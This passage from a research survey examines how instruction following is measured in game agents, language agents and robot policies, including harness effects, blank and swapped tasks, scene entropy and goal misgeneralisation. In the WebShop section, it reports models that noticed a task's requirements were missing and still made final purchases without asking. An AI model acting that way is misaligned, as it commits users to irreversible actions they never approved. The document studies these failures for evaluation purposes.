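Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The measure of planning is also a problem, because every failed attempt counts as 50 steps, the maximum. The average therefore mostly reflects how often the model fails. Across the four environments, the lower the starting success rate, the higher the average number of steps, so the measure may show only how difficult each environment was for this model.

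Their experiment on the first feature is stronger evidence. They added irrelevant text to the state in half of the training episodes, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, and kept the tasks, actions and rewards the same. The combined score in other environments rose in all six comparisons. The increase was between 6% and 33% with the second starting model. The paper reports 33% to 43% with the first, but calculating from the individual scores gives 20% to 30%.

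Even so, 14 of the 15 individual scores remained below those of the starting model. The extra text mostly reduced the drop in scores and did not produce new skills. It made the states both longer and more varied, and the experiment does not show which change helped.

Xi and colleagues instead emphasise the background knowledge a task needs, the form of the observations and the rules for valid actions. Several of these features, like the length of a state description, are properties of the interface and could change without changing the underlying task.

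### The same tasks for different kinds of agent

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) offers one set of tasks to agents that need different inputs. It has 37 types of grid-world task at four levels of difficulty, and can present the same situation as an image, a grid of text characters, a description in sentences or an array of numbers. Only one task type centres on following an instruction, so *Agentick* is mainly useful here for comparing agents and interfaces.

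The score compares an agent with a random agent and a hand-written reference program:

score = (agent's return − random return) ÷ (reference return − random return).

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it matches the reference program. Berseth compared frozen language models, which received no training on the tasks, with agents trained from images by PPO and with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model fine-tuned on examples from the reference programs.

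| Agent | Overall | Best category |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 250,000 examples | 0.447 | Navigation, 0.568 |
| GPT-5 mini, frozen | 0.309 | Generalisation, 0.437 |
| PPO | 0.287 | Multi-agent, 0.432 |

GPT-5 mini, a single model that had not been trained on the tasks, has a similar overall score to PPO, which is 148 separate networks. Each network was trained for two million steps on one task at one difficulty. The fine-tuned model led in four of the six categories but trailed GPT-5 mini in the "generalisation" category, which includes tasks such as inferring a rule from a demonstration.

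The ranking also depends on difficulty. PPO succeeded more often than GPT-5 mini in easy episodes (61% against 49%) but less often in expert ones (10% against 19%), so a benchmark with only the easy tasks would have put PPO ahead. Berseth notes that the agents differ in computing power, supervision and input format, so the results do not show which method is best in general. GPT-5 mini is also a cheaper model, not a flagship one.

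The harness, the software that passes observations to a model and turns its output into actions, had an even larger effect. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 with a harness that prompted it for an action straight away and 0.228 with one that prompted it to reason briefly first. Describing the grid in sentences instead of characters lowered the latter score to 0.181. After fine-tuning, the two harnesses gave nearly the same score (0.447 and 0.444), so the effect of a harness can depend on training.

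### Games that are new to the agent

Pretraining can give an agent a great deal of information about a game it has never played. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent based on Google's Gemini model that acts in many video games. Its ordinary tests start from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the menus, maps and items are familiar. For a harder test, the researchers held out entire games, so the visuals, menus and mechanics were all absent from the agent's game training.

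The two held-out games are ASKA, which has been available only since June 2024, and Minecraft, with instructions from the MineDojo benchmark. The web is full of text and video about Minecraft, so success there would show that the agent can apply Gemini's existing knowledge through unfamiliar controls. Success in ASKA would be better evidence that the agent can cope with a world it knows little about, though Gemini's training data may include some material about that game too. An average over the two games would mix these abilities.

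### A score belongs to a model and its interface

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a clear case of a harness changing the result. In its turn-based puzzle games, the agent receives no instructions and is not told the objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so it has to work out the rules and how to win by acting. Scores on these games are therefore not evidence about following instructions, but language models that follow instructions depend on harnesses in the same way.

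In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Testing with the Provider Adapter harness cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so higher spending does not explain the higher score.

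More reasoning at each turn did not make up for the lost history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) similarly credits retained reasoning and compression with tripling the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

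A harness determines how much of the history of observations and actions the model receives, and in what form. The same model is therefore a different policy in each harness, and each policy has its own score.

Which score to use depends on the claim. The 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do for a customer with the same features switched on. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their earlier moves. Models have to be compared in the same harness, because otherwise the difference could come from the software around them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage, like many other reports, compared the 7.8% with the 99.9%.

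*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the interface as part of the environment. If an experimenter changes the task description, the observations or the available actions, the environment counts as a different one, even if the underlying puzzle is the same. By this rule, BabyAI with a list of valid actions and BabyAI without one are two environments, and an agent's success in the first is not yet evidence about how it would do in the second.

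## Blank and swapped instructions

Most of the scores discussed so far measure only indirectly how much an agent's behaviour depends on its instruction. A more direct test changes the instruction while keeping the scene and history fixed, and checks whether the agent acts differently. In the notation introduced earlier, it compares π(a | o, u) with π(a | o, u′). The new instruction u′ can be blank or describe a different task.

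The test has to use a step where the right action depends on the instruction. The first move of the BabyAI episode described earlier would not work, because it was the same for both instructions.

### Acting on a blank task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 decision points from recorded episodes in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" and left the earlier actions and the current observation unchanged. The prompt let a model act or ask the user a question. Five language models each responded ten times at each decision point, and the table shows how often they acted.

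| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Liu and colleagues then separated states in which the history suggested a next step from states in which a choice was still open. For example, an agent that has picked up a cellphone and reached a closed safe has an obvious next step, opening the safe. If it has picked up the phone but not gone anywhere, it still has to choose a destination. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious and in 28.9% when a choice was open. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 99.5% and 95.4%.

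The overall rates therefore depend on which states were sampled. In ALFWorld, 104 of the 150 states had an obvious next step, 35 had an open choice and 11 were unclear. If the sample had contained equal numbers of obvious and open states, GPT-5.6 Sol would have acted in about 64% of responses instead of 81%.

### When acting is a reasonable guess

When the task is blank, the recorded actions still give a model evidence about the goal, because they came from an agent that knew the task. If that agent picked up a phone and walked to a safe, the user probably wanted the phone in the safe, and opening the safe does little harm if the guess is wrong. On this view, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved sensibly in ALFWorld, because it acted when the evidence was strong and mostly asked when the evidence was weak.

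Guessing is riskier in WebShop because purchases are final. In one state, the previous action had selected grey on a page for curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, inferred from the earlier click that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains. The guess may have been right, but asking a question would have taken little effort. This behaviour was not unusual. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that requirements were missing in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, according to labels assigned by another language model, but acted anyway.

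Liu and colleagues also measured how much guessing lowers success over whole episodes, using incomplete or contradictory tasks instead of blank ones. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" might become "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6 Sol never requested clarification, and its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, the altered task might omit which box to use for which result. The model requested clarification in 21% of episodes, and its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It failed 62 episodes that it had completed with the full task, and it had not requested clarification in 59 of them.

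### Replacing one task with another

A swapped task answers the objection about guessing, because it gives the model a complete goal. If the recorded action on a product page was to select blue and the new task specifies red, a model that still selects blue is not making a reasonable guess about missing information.

Liu and colleagues built 458 such swaps, using only steps where the recorded action was wrong for the new task and the new task was still achievable from that point. They measured persistence, the share of responses that repeat the recorded action under the new task.

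They applied the test to seven open models before and after 800 steps of fine-tuning on demonstrations, separately in each environment. The table shows persistence at both points.

| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 → 15.3 | 0.5 → 7.8 | 6.2 → 7.7 |
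| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 → 37.9 | 0.2 → 13.3 | 2.3 → 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

Fine-tuning increased persistence in 20 of 21 cases, even though the models could have learned to use the task, which every demonstration included in full. Except for Ministral-8B in ALFWorld, the models still changed their action more often than not, so fine-tuning weakened the task's influence but did not remove it.

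Part of the rise in persistence could come from models learning the command format, because they then produce fewer responses that the test program cannot read, and those responses counted as changes of action. But persistence also rose in 20 of 21 cases between step 20 and step 800, when format was probably less of a problem. The results would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which each model chose the recorded action under the original task.

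Low persistence does not mean that a model followed the new task either. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all three environments together and checked how often it took one step that they knew would work. In WebShop, it took this step in 78% of responses and repeated the old action in 11%. In ALFWorld, it took the step in 13% and repeated the old action in 7%. The other 80% of ALFWorld responses were different actions, some of which may also have been suitable.

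To test whether a model does better when it restates the task before acting, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that began with a restatement. Persistence still rose during training in all three environments. In one ALFWorld case, the model was holding a cellphone next to a drawer, and the new task was "put two cellphone in safe". It restated the task correctly but still put the phone in the drawer, as in the recording.

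The swap test did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model's high rate of action under a blank task may still reflect good guesses.

### A penalty for ignoring the task

Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning causes the problem because it rewards a model for predicting the recorded action by any means. A model can reduce its training loss by checking the product against the task before predicting a purchase, or by learning that purchases usually follow once all the options have been selected. During fine-tuning, the models' attention shifted from the words of the task to the current observation. This fits the explanation, although attention is weak evidence of what causes an action.

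Their remedy, TPNLL, compares how well the model predicts the same recorded response under two tasks. Let L_old be the prediction loss with the original task and L_new the loss with a similar but different task. If the model uses the task, the response should be harder to predict under the wrong one, so the ratio

ρ = L_new ÷ L_old

should be above 1. TPNLL adds a penalty when this ratio falls below its value at the start of training:

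penalty = max(0, log ρ_start − log ρ_now).

For example, suppose the losses are 1.2 and 1.0 at the start, and 0.33 and 0.30 later. The model now predicts the response better, but the ratio has fallen from 1.2 to 1.1. The penalty is log 1.2 − log 1.1 = 0.087, which the method multiplies by 0.3 before adding it to the ordinary loss.

On task types absent from training, the penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate across the three environments from 42.5% to 47.6%. It raised the rate by 5.5 points for Qwen3-14B and 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. When the replacement tasks were random rather than similar to the original, success was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a response about curtains is already implausible when the task is to buy shoes.

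Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with and without a related penalty. Each success rate is an average over three training runs.

| Environment | Persistence before training (%) | After ordinary training (%) | After training with penalty (%) | Success, ordinary (%) | Success, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 46.7 | 59.4 |
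| ScienceWorld | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| WebShop | 10.0 | 34.8 | 28.4 | 70.4 | 74.5 |

After ordinary training, the model completed 70% of WebShop episodes with unfamiliar types of product, yet it repeated the old action in 35% of responses to a swapped task. A success rate can hide this problem because the history in a normal episode comes from the agent's own pursuit of the current task, so following the history and following the task usually lead to the same action. The penalty reduced persistence but left it nearly three times as high as before training.

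### How much the scene gives away

The initial scene can also make an instruction redundant. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this with scene entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the task. If S is the initial scene and T is the task, then

H(T | S) = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations with scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those demonstrations in which the task is t. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, a scene with K_s tasks contributes (K_s ÷ K) × log₂ K_s bits, where K is the total number of tasks.

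*RoboFollow* is a benchmark for vision-language-action models, which are pretrained models fine-tuned to turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. These models learn by imitation, and they control robot arms, mostly in simulation. Their scores do not measure how game agents behave, but the same tests could be built for games.

The benchmark has 75 training tasks in six groups, and the tasks in a group share an initial scene. Four groups have 16 tasks, one has seven and one has four, so the scene entropy is

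(64 ÷ 75) × log₂ 16 + (7 ÷ 75) × log₂ 7 + (4 ÷ 75) × log₂ 4 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits.

This is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for such policies, averages 0.880 bits over its four ten-task suites. In two of the suites, every task has its own scene, so the entropy is zero. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. The Long suite has 0.200 bits, the value expected if two of its ten tasks share a scene.

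These groupings also determine how well a policy could do without reading the instruction. Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap* that a policy that always attempts the same task in a given scene can succeed on at most one of the k tasks that share that scene. Its maximum success rate is therefore 100% on Spatial and Object, 10% on Goal and 90% on Long.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three policies without instructions. These policies normally score between 85% and 99% on every suite. The table compares their success rates without instructions to the ceiling.

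| LIBERO suite | Scene entropy (bits) | Ceiling without reading (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0.5 (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 100 | 83.2 | 68.2 | 28.0 |
| Object | 0 | 100 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| Goal | 3.322 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| Long | 0.200 | 90 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 15.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT came close to the ceiling on most suites, so its scores with normal instructions on Spatial, Object and Long are almost no evidence that it follows instructions. A high score on Goal is much better evidence, because a policy that ignored the text could not have achieved it.

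The drop for π0 is harder to interpret. On Spatial and Object, it had all the information it needed without the instruction, yet it failed most of the time. It may have relied on the instruction anyway, or the empty input may have disrupted the policy because it was unlike anything in training. Results for the same policy also vary between laboratories. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports 22% for π0.5 on Object with an empty instruction, compared with 56.6% in the table.

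Training a policy without instructions from the start avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. In *LangForce* (2026), such a policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. Instructions therefore raised the success rate by about three percentage points on that test.

Scene entropy applies to grid worlds too, but it must be calculated from the instructions the generator could have issued for each room, rather than from a list of training rooms. Nearly every BabyAI room occurs only once, so grouping demonstrations by exact room would give one task per scene and an entropy of zero. In a room with seven different objects, GoToLocal has seven possible instructions, or log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits, and PutNextLocal has 42 ordered pairs, or log₂ 42 = 5.4 bits.

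An agent may stop needing its instruction partway through an episode, even when scene entropy is high. ALFWorld's rooms allow many tasks at the start, but after a few actions an agent can often infer the next step from the history. The ceiling of one in k also doesn't apply if an agent can try several tasks before time runs out, like the agent that visits every object in a BabyAI room.

### A different task in a familiar scene

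Hou and Zhao kept LIBERO's table layouts and wrote 59 new tasks of four types for them. If the original task was to put a bowl on a plate, a new one might be to put it on the stove. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changes | New tasks | Success of π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 38 | 29.3 |
| Place to put it | 13 | 0.0 |
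| Description of which bowl to use | 5 | 11.0 |
| Action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7 |

The policy failed all 260 episodes in which the destination changed. Hou and Zhao conclude that it almost completely ignored descriptions of the destination. However, they checked only that a robot could physically complete each task, not that the policy had learned the necessary movements. A policy that correctly linked the word "stove" to the stove but had never been trained to place a bowl there could also fail.

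Fang and colleagues made a similar test more informative by also recording how often a policy completed the old task. Averaged over four sets of new instructions, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of episodes and the old one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%. Lack of skill cannot explain such a high rate of success at the old task.

They then removed the object that the old task required and kept the new instruction. In the set where they tried this, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So in many of the episodes it had failed, the policy could do the new task but went for the familiar object instead.

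Hou and Zhao found that fine-tuning π0.5 on new tasks helped much less when the training set was larger. Fine-tuning on a single new task raised success on that task from about 4% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but when the other 39 original tasks were added, it reached only 4%. Each test had only 50 episodes, but the drop is plausible because most of the original tasks reward a policy for relying on the scene.

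### Depending on words without understanding them

*RoboFollow* tests only actions that also occur in training, to rule out lack of skill as an explanation for failure. The table illustrates its four levels with the benchmark's first scene, a set of identical blocks among coloured balls and a cylinder. The intent score measures whether the policy goes for the right object and place, even if it then fails to complete the task. The table gives scores for π0.5 with the task's instruction and with an empty one.

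| Level | What changes | Example | Intent score | With no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Pick up the block to the right of the red ball | 99.1 | 16.0 |
| L1 | Layout | The same words, with the red and green balls swapped | 45.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | Instruction | The block to the left of the red cylinder, in the familiar layout | 58.0 | 16.6 |
| L3 | Both | The block to the right of the green ball, in a new layout | 44.9 | 17.4 |

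At L0, removing the instruction lowered the intent score from 99.1 to 16.0. Without it, the policy completed 6.3% of the tasks, or one in 16, as expected from a policy that always attempts the same task. The intent score is higher than the completion rate because the 16 tasks start with only three different blocks, so going to the right block earns partial credit on several of them.

π0.5 therefore passes the blank test at L0, since its behaviour clearly depends on the instruction. Yet when the balls changed places, its score fell by more than half. A policy could get 99% at L0 by treating "the block to the right of the red ball" as the name of a fixed spot on the table, without connecting the words to the ball. Blanking the instruction would not reveal this, and neither would swapping it for another familiar one. Moving the ball does.

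Handling the blocks was not the difficulty, since a separate execution score stayed within two points of the intent score at every level. Most of the other policies did worse at L1, where six of the nine scored zero in this scene. These six included π0, which scored 98.2 at L0.

Guo and colleagues tried several remedies in a second scene, where objects differ in colour, size and shape. One was to build a policy on a stronger vision-language model, which answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while the model inside π0.5 answered three. The new policy's intent score still fell from 67.9 at L0 to 6.3 at L1. Evidently, a policy built on a model that can describe a scene does not necessarily use that description when it acts.

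Another remedy, guidance, exaggerates the effect of the instruction. It computes the policy's action with the instruction and without it, then moves further in the direction of the difference:

a = a_blank + ω × (a_instruction − a_blank), with ω above 1.

Fang and colleagues used this method in LIBERO's scenes, and π0.5 touched the object named in a new instruction 40.5% of the time, up from 30.8%. In *RoboFollow*'s second scene, a similar method with ω = 1.2 lowered the intent score at L0 from 93.6 to 55.9. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to scene entropy. The blank action is a stable starting point when a scene suggests one task, but an arbitrary guess when it allows 16. A method that helps in scenes with one obvious task may therefore fail in scenes with many possible tasks, where the instruction matters most.

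More demonstrations per task did not close the gap between L0 and the other levels. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the score at L3 from 41.5 to 53.0 but had almost no effect at L2. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more layouts, the remedy that experiments with game agents suggest.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that goes to where the red ball used to be may still move skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, from a capability failure. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something other than the intended goal, whereas in a capability failure it gets stuck or acts at random.

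Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to that end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

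This behaviour could mean that the agent had learned to move right, or that it had learned to reach the wall next to the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases, so moving right was the better description of its goal.

In a second game, the agent opened chests with keys and received a reward for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good way to earn reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

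These agents received no instructions, so the experiments show how reinforcement learning can attach behaviour to the wrong feature, but they don't show how agents treat language. An instructed agent can fail in the same way. If the ball is always in the far corner during training, an agent told to "go to the ball" may learn to go to the corner, and it may still go elsewhere when told to "go to the key". This agent would pass a swap test but fail when the ball was somewhere else.

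A low score after such a move does not by itself show which kind of failure occurred. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be, on average, for agents pursuing different possible goals and for policies with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A simpler check there is to record where the agent goes, as Fang and colleagues did by counting completions of the old task.

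More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in levels where the coin had been moved. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method called ACE, whose agent reached the coin without such training. However, the agent continued to learn in the changed levels, though without rewards, so the test was not zero-shot.

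Slightly varying the training environment does not always stop agents from relying on an unintended cue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and then let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner.

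## Changed appearance, starting conditions and noise

The CoinRun agent kept running to the right after the coin had been moved, so stable behaviour can be a fault. A robustness test therefore has to check that an agent behaves the same way when the task is unchanged and differently when the task changes.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, define a measure for each half of the test. They fix a physical situation s, recorded with a real robot, and a list of the actions available in it. Let a\*(x, s) be the correct action for instruction x. A rewording x⁺ leaves the correct action the same, while an altered task x⁻ changes it:

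a\*(x⁺, s) = a\*(x, s) and a\*(x⁻, s) ≠ a\*(x, s).

Decision invariance is how often a model chooses correctly both before and after a task is reworded, which requires making the same choice twice. Decision sensitivity is how often it chooses correctly both before and after a task is altered so that the correct choice changes.

Suppose a robot can open a drawer and lift a cup. "Open the drawer before lifting the cup" and "lift the cup after opening the drawer" describe the same sequence, so giving the robot both instructions tests its invariance to wording. Changing "before" to "after" in the first instruction reverses the sequence, so comparing the robot's behaviour on the original and changed versions tests its sensitivity to meaning.

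Liu, Yang and Lei tested four language models, which worked from text and chose from the list of actions without controlling a robot.

| Model | Decision invariance (%) | Decision sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 81.4 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 47.1 |

All four models were better at keeping a correct choice than at updating it. Every figure in the table matches a whole number of cases out of 102, the number of task families that combine several requirements, such as inspecting exactly two objects and excluding a third. Mistral's gap is therefore only six cases and could be due to chance, but the other gaps are between 12 and 19 points.

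GLM-5 and Mistral also made mistakes when combining requirements that they could handle separately. GLM-5 solved 82% of the combined tasks for which it had met every requirement separately, and Mistral solved 61%. Qwen2.5 solved 100% of its tasks of this kind, but only 64.5% of all combined tasks.

### Game agents in altered games

Most tests of game agents measure success over whole episodes and check only for stability. Procgen, for example, varies the background and the placement of objects and obstacles from level to level. When an agent does worse on new levels, the score does not show which change was responsible.

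*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a 3D survival game with 20 tasks that share the same controls, physics and reward. Experimenters can vary one factor at a time, such as the colour of objects, the number of predators or the width of a gap. However, the standard benchmark mostly varies the terrain and leaves colours, shapes and sizes fixed, so its scores provide little evidence about how agents handle changed appearance. Standard agents made progress on most of the tasks but remained far below human performance.

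Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. Some changes affect only appearance, such as an object's colour. Many others make the game easier. For example, one variation of Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. If an agent scores lower in an easier game, greater difficulty cannot explain the drop, whereas it might explain a drop on CrafText's new goals.

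Several kinds of agent, tested on 17 games with about 30 variations, all did significantly worse overall on the variations. This can happen when an agent relies on a shortcut. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. This shortcut fails when the opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent, although the ball is as visible as before.

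The size of the drop depended on the agent's design. SCoBots, which works with objects instead of raw pixels, lost about 20%, the least of any agent. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the other pixel-based agents, still averaged above human expert level in the altered games, so an agent can lose a lot of its score and still play very well. Blüml and colleagues also tested 128 people on 15 of the games and report that the people, unlike the agents, could maintain their performance in many of the variations.

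All of these agents trained with sticky actions, meaning that 25% of the time the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. This noise makes it harder to succeed by replaying a memorised sequence of moves, but it evidently did not make the agents robust to other kinds of change.

Noise in observations can do more harm at some moments than at others. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents in two grid worlds. In CookieWorld, a noise level of 30% reduced the success rate by nearly 40%. In SymbolWorld, an observation during the episode tells the agent which symbol to reach, and every failure came from going to the wrong one. If noise corrupts that observation, the agent may competently pursue the wrong goal for the rest of the episode.

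None of these agents received written instructions, and few robustness tests use grid-world agents that do. CrafText tests rewording, and BabyAI++ tests altered dynamics, although its new floor tiles sometimes require new behaviour. The success rates in BabyAI++ understate the disruption. On the red-ball level, FiLM's success rate fell by 13 points between training and test, but its average episode length nearly doubled, from 6.8 to 13.1 steps. The image-only agent's average rose only from 7.0 to 7.3 steps.

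On another level, where the target object changes every episode, Cao and colleagues used an agent that combined attention for the tile descriptions with FiLM for the instruction. Its success rate fell only from 76% to 73% in the test. But an agent without any text reached 63%, so most of that score is weak evidence of robust instruction following.

### Seven changes to a robot's task

Tests for robot policies are better developed, and their methods could be copied in grid worlds. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes one of seven factors at a time in the 40 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives success rates for three of the ten policies tested, and the average drop across all ten.

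| Factor | Example of a change | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) | UniVLA (%) | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Camera | Another angle or distance | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 62 |
| Starting pose | Different joint angles in the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Blur or fog in the image | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 30 |
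| Lighting | Another colour or direction of light | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 30 |
| Instruction | A rewording by a language model | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 25 |
| Background | Other wall or table textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 23 |

Some policies' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% when the camera viewpoint or the starting pose changed. Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which is a fair description of a 2° to 10° camera tilt but less so of the largest changes, which move the camera by up to 75° around the scene or double its distance. The benchmark's five difficulty levels do not separate small changes from large ones, because they are based on how many of four policies solved a task.

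In follow-up tests on layout, Fei and colleagues measured the effects of adding objects and moving the target separately. Extra objects hardly affected five of the policies, including π0, but moving the target greatly reduced their success. These policies had probably learned where the target usually was, as *RoboFollow* also found when objects changed places.

Some of the policies' apparent robustness to new lighting came from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which gave them a close view. With only the external camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. Under new lighting, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 68%, compared with 86% for the ordinary version.

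Separate tests can also overestimate how well a policy copes when several things change together. If s₀ is the normal success rate and s₁ and s₂ are the rates under two separate changes, independent effects would give

s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ ÷ s₀.

If noise and a new layout affected OpenVLA-OFT independently, its success rates of 76.7% with noise and 77.1% with a new layout would imply 61% with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes in 2,000 trials each, and success rates were consistently lower than independence would imply.

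### Why stability under rewording is weak evidence

Rewording the instruction reduced performance less than most other changes, even when the new wording avoided the original keywords, for example by calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". A policy might still succeed because it understands the phrase, or because it ignores the instruction and acts on the scene alone.

Further tests supported the second explanation. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on LIBERO's Object suite. When Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", the policies almost never completed the new task and tended to carry out the original one. The same policies were stable under rewording, but that is evidence of understanding only if a policy also changes its behaviour when the task changes in the same scene.

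Fei and colleagues report a significant drop in the blank test only on the Long suite, which is puzzling. All tasks in the Goal suite share a single scene, so one would expect the largest drop there, as Fang and colleagues found.

Translating the instructions shows how much the scene matters. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages. The table gives OpenVLA-OFT's success rates in English and two of these languages.

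| LIBERO suite | English (%) | Spanish (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 63.8 | 55.8 |
| Object | 98.4 | 97.8 | 76.0 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Long | 94.5 | 83.4 | 65.0 |

With Spanish instructions, the policy does about as well on Goal as one that always attempts the same task, although its results on the Object suite alone would suggest that it understands Spanish almost as well as English. Its performance also drops on Spatial, where each scene determines the task, so unfamiliar text probably disrupts the policy even when it doesn't need the information. A change in behaviour after a change in wording is therefore evidence of understanding only if the new behaviour is correct.

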